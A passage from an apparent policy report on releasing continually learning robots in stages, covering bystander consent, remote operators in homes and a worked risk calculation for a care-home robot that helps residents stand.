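Plans and thresholds deal with changes that somebody expected. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) considers robots that keep learning things nobody chose in advance. It argues that such a robot will sometimes act against people's values however carefully its makers train it, so society has to decide when the remaining risk is acceptable. Following the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, it suggests treating their release as a social experiment that people run in small, documented steps and can change or stop.

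In their view, the remaining risk is acceptable only if it is limited, justified and open to review. Whether it is limited depends on how likely the harm is, how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are and whether anyone can undo the harm. Whether it is justified depends on who bears the risk and who had the power to accept it. A popular technology can fail this condition, because people may accept it when they lack information or a real alternative. The judgment has to stay open to review because circumstances change. The paper's example is playground equipment that was safe until hotter summers made it burn children.

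The experiment has four stages. Developers first test the robot and make its appearance match its abilities, for instance by removing eyes that can't see. A panel that includes people who know the workplace then decides where the robot may be used. Next, an organisation such as a hospital or museum lets the robot learn on the job under several overseers, who rule out habits that cause trouble. Finally, the robot enters private homes, where it may learn only within the limits set at the previous stage.

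The proposal limits exposure and allows a release to be reversed, but it sets no numerical thresholds, such as how many incidents in a museum should keep a robot out of homes. Van Lier and colleagues also leave open who would supervise the process. An organisation that wanted to use the proposal would have to add measured thresholds like those in the Levels of Earned Autonomy.

Results from the third stage also may not fully carry over to the fourth. Eide and Holt would not let evidence from an institution count towards permission in a private home, where there are no trained staff and every floor plan is different. On that view, a robot with a perfect year in a hospital would have to start again under supervision in a home. The hospital stage would still be worthwhile, because it exposes the worst faults where somebody can press the stop button.

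Home robots have reached the market in a different order. 1X sold NEO directly to households, which will learn how it behaves around children, pets and visitors by using it.

#### People who never agreed to take part

A town can't ask every pedestrian for permission before it tries out delivery robots. Towns have the same problem with new traffic schemes, which they introduce all the time by relying on public notice, a decision by officials residents can vote out, and compensation for anyone who gets hurt.

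California requires a driverless car company to tell local authorities in writing which roads it will use, when it will start and at what hours, but the authorities can't veto the plan. People can object during the California Public Utilities Commission's protest period, before the commission decides, though in practice organisations do this more easily than individuals. A council that ran its own trial could do better by choosing streets where people have another route, and by asking people who use a walking frame or a white cane to help set the threshold.

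#### Remote operators in the home

In a private home, the person supervising the early stages may be a stranger. According to the litigator on Mondaq, NEO can do 60% to 70% of its work by itself, and for the rest a person in California wearing a headset controls it and can see into the buyer's home. The buyer can agree to this when ordering the robot, but a visiting friend, a cleaner or a neighbour's child hasn't agreed and may not realise that somebody is watching.

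The operator has much the same job as the test driver in a driverless car, but works with a delay and sees only what the robot's cameras show. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that human intervention gives little protection when the operator lacks the information, time or authority to act. For example, an operator may have time to free a robot stuck behind a chair but not to stop it from falling.

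Remote help also makes the robot's record hard to interpret. If NEO finishes 100 chores in a week, a person may have done 35 of them, probably the hardest. Before a company withdraws the operators, it should show how the robot performs on those 35 without help, since its success rate on the 65 easier ones doesn't measure that.

California requires a special permit for remote drivers, who steer and brake a car, and an ordinary driving licence for remote assistants, who only advise it. A similar distinction would suit home robots, because an operator who moves the robot's arms near a child needs more training than one who tells it which drawer to open. The robot could also show a light whenever an operator is connected, so visitors can leave the room or ask the owner to end the session.

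Taking a capability back is harder in a home than on the road. A robotaxi company owns its cars and can park them all overnight, but a person with a NEO at home may have bought it and come to depend on it. Van Lier and colleagues suggest teams to disable dangerous robots and remove them from homes, along with insurance for people who get hurt. But if a manufacturer disables lifting after an accident, an owner who can't carry her own laundry loses that help the same day. The manufacturer should tell her in the contract, before she buys the robot, which functions it may withdraw, whether she would get any money back, and who would do the lifting in the meantime.

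## A worked decision: a care-home robot that helps residents stand

Suppose a care home with 50 residents already uses the lunch-tray robot described earlier. The maker offers an upgrade that adds two powered handles and new software so the robot can help residents stand up from a chair. The manager can refuse the upgrade, allow it with a carer supervising every stand, or let the robot work alone. The home, robot and upgrade are invented. Invented figures are labelled, and figures credited to a study are real.

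The manager starts with the capability request (all details invented):

- Robot: the wheeled tray robot with its current software, plus handles that can take up to a third of a resident's weight
- Task: help a seated resident rise and take hold of their own walker, then back away
- People: 12 residents whose care plans say they need one carer to help them stand
- Place and time: chairs in the lounge and dining room, 8 a.m. to 8 p.m., about 20 stands a day
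- Supervision: to be decided
- Changes: no learning on site, and no software update without a new request

### Staff injuries and residents' falls

To test the need, she first states a goal that doesn't mention a robot: residents who ask for help to stand get it within five minutes, and neither they nor the carers get hurt.

In *Nonfatal Injuries Among Skilled Nursing and Residential Care Facility Workers*, Saif, Reichard and colleagues estimate that American emergency departments treated 302 injuries a year for every 10,000 full-time nursing and residential care workers between 2015 and 2022. Overexertion and awkward movements caused 116 of the 302. At that rate, a hypothetical home with 30 full-time carers would have one such injury about every three years. The figure includes strains from work other than moving residents, but excludes back pain that isn't treated in an emergency department.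 The injury rate in nursing and residential care hardly changed in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026).

Residents fall far more often than carers strain their backs. Gertner, Dvir and colleagues (2026), in *Falls Among Residents Living in Care Homes Using Real‐Time Data Collection*, found 1,249 falls a year per 1,000 residents in English care homes, which would mean about 62 a year in this home. (The paper also counts 23,621 falls among 12,012 residents in one year, or nearly two each, so 62 may be too low.)

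Only some of these falls happen while someone is getting up. Yang, Komisar and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Fall Biomechanics on Risk for Hip Fracture*, analysed 2,377 falls recorded on camera in two Canadian homes. Among the falls from standing height, 44% happened while the resident was standing or moving between positions, and the rest while walking. Applying that share to all 62 falls gives 27, a generous upper limit on the number a standing aid could affect.

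A robot that comes when called also can't help a resident who doesn't call. *Fall incidents unraveled* describes 26 filmed falls by three frail residents, and the resident was alone in 88% of the falls. The upgrade would therefore prevent falls mainly if residents stop getting up by themselves because they expect quick help.

### What a hoist and one carer can do

ACC's *Techniques for moving and handling people*, a guide from New Zealand's accident insurer, already lists several ways to help someone stand: supervision, one carer, two carers, or a standing hoist, which raises a person from sitting. Some carers also wear a powered support. *Identification of care tasks for the use of wearable transfer support robots* reports observations from two nursing facilities that had used such devices daily for more than two years, mostly for transfers and toileting. This shows that staff will keep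 using the devices, but not that the devices prevent injuries.

Hoists and other powered lifting aids probably prevent some staff injuries. Hegewald, Berge and colleagues (2018), in *Do Technical Aids for Patient Handling Prevent Musculoskeletal Complaints*, combined four studies and found 22% fewer injury claims after the aids arrived, though they rate the certainty of the evidence as low to very low. The one randomised trial among them divided nine hospital units into three groups. In the group that aimed to end strenuous lifting, claims fell from 9.3 to 6.1 per 100,000 paid hours, while in the group that carried on as usual they rose from 5.1 to 7.6. But the first group started with the highest rate, so some of its fall may have been a return to normal.

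Results from studies without a control group vary widely. *The Effect of Interventions on Preventing Musculoskeletal Injuries Related to Nurses Work* includes a study of seven care facilities in which handling injuries fell by 59.8% after a programme of lifting devices and ergonomics. *Interventions to reduce work-related musculoskeletal disorders among healthcare staff in nursing homes* includes a study of 11,603 staff in which compensation claims fell by 11% in the first year and 14% in the second. If a programme starts after an unusually bad year, injuries are likely to fall whether or not it works, so the 22% is a better figure to plan with.

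If the robot reduced this home's overexertion injuries by a further 22%, it would prevent one emergency visit every 13 years, which is a weak reason to buy it. The home may also get more use out of the equipment it owns, since *Injury prevention in fatigue-prone nursing environments* (2026) finds that staff often underuse lifting aids, partly because there aren't enough of them.

The better argument for the robot is that residents would wait less. The number of carers needed for a hoist depends on an assessment of the person, the place and the equipment, according to *Moving and handling equipment*, guidance from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator. Sometimes it takes at least two, one to work the hoist and one to keep the person in a safe position. In an article from the safety charity RoSPA, Nuno Santos Lopes, research director at a care provider, says that many homes require two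 for everybody, and that this can leave a resident waiting in distress to get to the toilet when one trained carer could have helped at once.

He may be right about many residents, but the evidence for using one carer is poor too. A briefing by Research in Practice (2023) found no evidence on how well it works for any group. The manager would have to assess each resident and keep records of what happens.

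The time at stake is considerable. *Time Efficiency and Ergonomic Assessment of a Robotic Wheelchair Transfer System* timed transfers between a bed and a wheelchair, with eight able-bodied people acting as carers. A mechanical lift took 526 seconds on average and the robotic system took 144. The robot's users also bent and twisted their backs less. In carers' time, that comes to:

| Method | Carer-minutes per transfer |
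|---|---|
| Mechanical lift, two carers throughout | 17.5 |
| Mechanical lift, one carer | 8.8 |
| Robotic system, one carer | 2.4 |

More than half of the saving between the first row and the last comes from sending one carer instead of two, which requires no robot. The robot in the study saves the rest, about six minutes a transfer, compared with one carer using a hoist. The home can't assume its own upgrade would save as much, because the robot in the study moves people between a bed and a wheelchair, and a standing hoist may be quicker than the hoist used there.

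So the manager tries the cheaper options first. She borrows a second standing hoist for two months and reassesses which residents need two carers. Waits of more than five minutes fall from 12 a day to five, which is still above the two a day she had decided beforehand would be tolerable (all three daily figures are invented). There is still a need, but it is much smaller than the maker's sales team would have described.

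### What trials of robotic aids have found

The closest trial to this request is very recent and very small. Mahdi, Buchner and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Rollator Assistance for Sit-to-Stand Transfers in Older Adults with Mobility Challenges*, tested SkyWalker, a walker with powered handles that rise and move forward over three seconds. They enrolled seven patients at a German geriatric hospital. One couldn't stand up during the introduction and withdrew. The other six, aged 70 to 84, were each due to stand five times with an ordinary wheeled walker and five times with each of two handle movements:

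| Aid | Successful stands out of 30 | Average effort (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary walker | 30 | 2.3 |
| SkyWalker, straight path | 27 | 1.5 |
| SkyWalker, S-shaped path | 21 | 2.5 |

The robot made standing less reliable in this group. The nine failures on the S-shaped path include three stands that one patient declined to attempt after failing twice, though she had managed all five on the straight path. Another patient said the S-shaped movement felt unnatural. The lower average effort on the straight path may be due to chance, and only three of the six patients found it easier than the ordinary walker.

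Everyone who finished the trial could already stand with an ordinary walker, so it couldn't have shown that the robot helps people who would otherwise fail to stand. Mahdi and colleagues mention an earlier smart walker that did raise success rates among older people with motor impairments. But their own results suggest that the path the handles follow matters a lot, so evidence about one powered walker may not apply to another.

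Nobody got hurt, but a team member supervised every stand, and the trial excluded people with cognitive impairment. That would rule out many care home residents. In Komisar, Dojnov and colleagues' *Injuries from falls by older adults in long-term care captured on video* (2022), 68% of the residents with available medical records had moderate to severe cognitive impairment.

A brochure could also cite a Korean trial of an electric mobile lift misleadingly labelled a "transfer robot". In *The effectiveness of care robots in alleviating physical burden and pain* (Jung, Jeong and Kwon, 2024), 22 carers moved models standing in for patients, with and without the lift. With it, activity in the carers' back muscles fell from 44% of its maximum to 12%, and they reported less pain. This result supports the hoist the home already has. The hoist's main drawback is that it is slow. Each transfer took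 14.7 minutes with the lift and 4.5 without it, although the carers got faster with practice.

Injury counts and timings may miss part of the benefit. *A rise-assisting robot extends life space and improves facial expressions* argues that such robots could let nursing home residents move around more of the building. If a resident spends the afternoon in the garden because getting up has become easier, an accident book won't record that benefit.

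### Expected injuries with and without the robot

Most failed stands end with the resident sitting back down. The dangerous ones end in a fall, so "failure" here means a fall. The manager uses these figures:

- The robot would help with 20 stands a day, or 7,300 a year (invented).
- With a hoist and one carer, a resident falls once in 5,000 stands (invented).
- Quicker help from the robot would prevent three falls a year by residents who now get up alone (invented).
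- A fall injures the resident 38% of the time. This figure is real. Komisar and colleagues found injuries in 912 of 2,388 filmed falls, from bruises to fractures.

Without the robot, the hoist leads to about 1.5 falls a year and residents getting up alone have the three that the robot would prevent. That makes about 4.5 falls and 1.7 injuries. With the robot, the result depends on how often it fails:

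| Falls in robot-assisted stands (invented) | Falls a year | Injuries a year with the robot | Injuries a year without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 3.7 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 1 in 1,600 | 4.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.3 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 1 in 500 | 14.6 | 5.6 | 1.7 |

The decision changes if the robot's fall rate reaches about one in 1,600 stands. It depends just as much on the assumption that quicker help will prevent three falls. If quicker help prevents none, the robot has to match the hoist's rate of one fall in 5,000 stands.

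Most of these injuries would be minor. Only 4% of the falls that Komisar and colleagues studied sent the resident to a hospital or clinic or required stitches. But Yang and colleagues, working in the same two homes, found that 30 of 2,377 falls broke a hip, and note that nearly a quarter of people who break a hip die within a year. All 30 of those falls were from standing height. A robot that fails when the resident is nearly upright is therefore more dangerous than one that fails just above the seat, and the home should record how far up each failure happens.

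The SkyWalker trial is too small to show which row of the table is right. The patients made at most 57 recorded attempts with the robot, and nobody fell. By the 3/n rule, the true fall rate could still be as high as one in 19 stands, which is more than 80 times the break-even rate.

The trial does suggest how much depends on the carer. On SkyWalker's better path, one stand in ten failed. At that rate, this home's robot would have two incomplete stands a day. To stay below one fall in 1,600 stands, fewer than one in 160 of those incomplete stands could end in a fall. An attentive carer with a hand on the resident's back might achieve that. If the robot worked alone and one incomplete stand in 50 ended in a fall (an invented figure), the home would be in the bottom row of the table, with more than three times as many injuries as it has without the robot.

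### A stronger robot with cameras

The old tray gripper could hold 3 kilograms. The new handles have to support a third of a resident's weight, or about 230 newtons for a hypothetical 70-kilogram resident. That is well above the 140-newton chest limit given earlier, so the handles could hurt someone, by accident or on purpose.

In this home, the most likely misuse is probably a hurried carer using the handles to lift a resident who would rather stay in her chair. A rule that the resident must say yes before each lift would help, and so would asking residents every week whether the robot has moved them against their will. To guard against outside attackers, the manager should insist on a switch, wired into the power supply for the handles' motors, that a carer has to hold down throughout the lift. Someone who hijacked the robot at night could still drive it around but couldn't use the handles.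 The maker should also explain what happens to a resident who is halfway up if the carer releases the switch.

The cameras are intrusive even if nobody misuses them. The robot has to watch a resident closely several times a day to guide her hands and monitor her balance. Eide and Holt propose that a care-home meal robot rely on thermal and depth sensors, and use colour video only for short periods of authorised fault-finding. They cite research in which people found colour cameras more intrusive. The same rule would suit this robot if it can do its job with those sensors.

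Keeping the robot in the lounge and dining room limits the intrusion but also the benefit. Gertner and colleagues found that 52% of falls happened in bedrooms and 13% in bathrooms, so the maker will eventually propose letting the robot into those rooms. The researchers who filmed falls in Canada put no cameras in either. *Reduction in Fall Rate in Dementia Managed Care Through Video Incident Review* reports that staff found filming in private bedrooms acceptable after a while. But the camera records residents, not staff, getting dressed, so the manager should treat bedrooms as a separate request.

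### The answer and the first stage

She should refuse to let the robot work alone. In the only closely comparable trial, someone supervised every stand, and the one-in-50 estimate is well above the break-even rate. Eide and Holt would also refuse, because their scheme allows physical assistance only with live supervision, however good the robot's record.

Choosing between refusal and supervised use is harder. A cautious manager could reasonably refuse, because the second hoist has already solved most of the problem. But five residents a day still wait too long, and a resident who can't finish standing will usually end up back in the chair if a carer is beside them. A small supervised trial is worth running if the residents want it. It would not have been worth running if the second hoist had cut the long waits to two a day.

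The first stage could look like this (all figures invented):

| What to fix | First stage |
|---|---|
| Residents | Six of the 12, who can follow instructions and have agreed |
| Amount | 10 stands a day for 24 weeks, or 1,680 stands |
| Supervision | One trained carer within reach, holding the switch, with no other task |
| Threshold for widening | No falls, and at most 10 stands that the resident can't complete or in which the carer has to take her weight |
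| Suspension | Any fall, until the home knows the cause |
| End of the trial | A second fall, or any injury that needs treatment |
| Person responsible | The deputy manager, by name |

If a robot left ten stands incomplete out of 1,680, we could be 95% confident that its true failure rate is no higher than about one in 100. A robot that fails about once in 200 stands has a 77% chance of passing. One that failed as often as SkyWalker did on its better path would reach ten incomplete stands in about ten days.

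Falls are too rare to assess in the same way. Even with no falls in 1,680 stands, the true rate could still be as high as one in 560, nearly three times the break-even rate. Showing that the rate is no higher than one in 1,600 would take about 4,800 stands without a fall. Three homes using the same robot, software and rules could complete that many in 24 weeks. Until then, if the robot passes the first stage, the home should use it with more residents under the same supervision, but shouldn't claim that it is safer than the hoist.

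The rule about a second fall works fairly well. It would have about an 85% chance of stopping a robot that drops someone once in 500 stands, but only about a 5% chance of stopping a robot as safe as the hoist.

The deputy manager decides whether the robot starts again after a suspension, and any carer can stop it without asking her. She shouldn't manage a budget that would benefit if the home needed fewer carers. Giving her this decision doesn't remove the home's own duty, because HSE makes the employer responsible for ensuring that the risks of moving each resident are properly assessed.

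### The same request for the night shift

Now suppose the maker asks to let the robot work at night, when only one carer is on duty and she has nobody to call. There are five assisted stands a night, or 1,825 a year, and because waits are longer, quicker help would prevent six falls a year instead of three (these figures are invented). Without the robot there would be about 6.4 falls a year, including those with the hoist. The break-even rate rises from one fall in 1,600 stands to one in 290.

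This makes supervised use more attractive, because a carer who finishes sooner can reach the next resident before that resident tries to stand alone. If the robot has passed its daytime stage, the manager could allow it at night with the carer holding the switch.

The calculation now also seems to favour letting the robot work alone, but only if few incomplete stands end in a fall. If one in 50 does, the robot would cause one fall in 500 stands, or 3.7 a year, against 6.4 without it. If one in 20 does, it would cause about nine a year and do more harm than good. Nobody has measured this rate, and the home can't safely measure it by leaving frail people alone with the robot. A resident who fell might also wait longer for help. In *Fall incidents unraveled*, staff took eight minutes on average to answer a call, and once took 33.

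The comparison also leaves out a second night carer, who could prevent some of the same six falls and do many other jobs. If the home can't find one, the robot could answer the bell, bring the resident her walker and call the carer, none of which requires powered handles. If a resident's care plan requires two carers, the robot should not help her stand at any hour, because these trials didn't test whether a robot can do the second carer's job of keeping her in a safe position.
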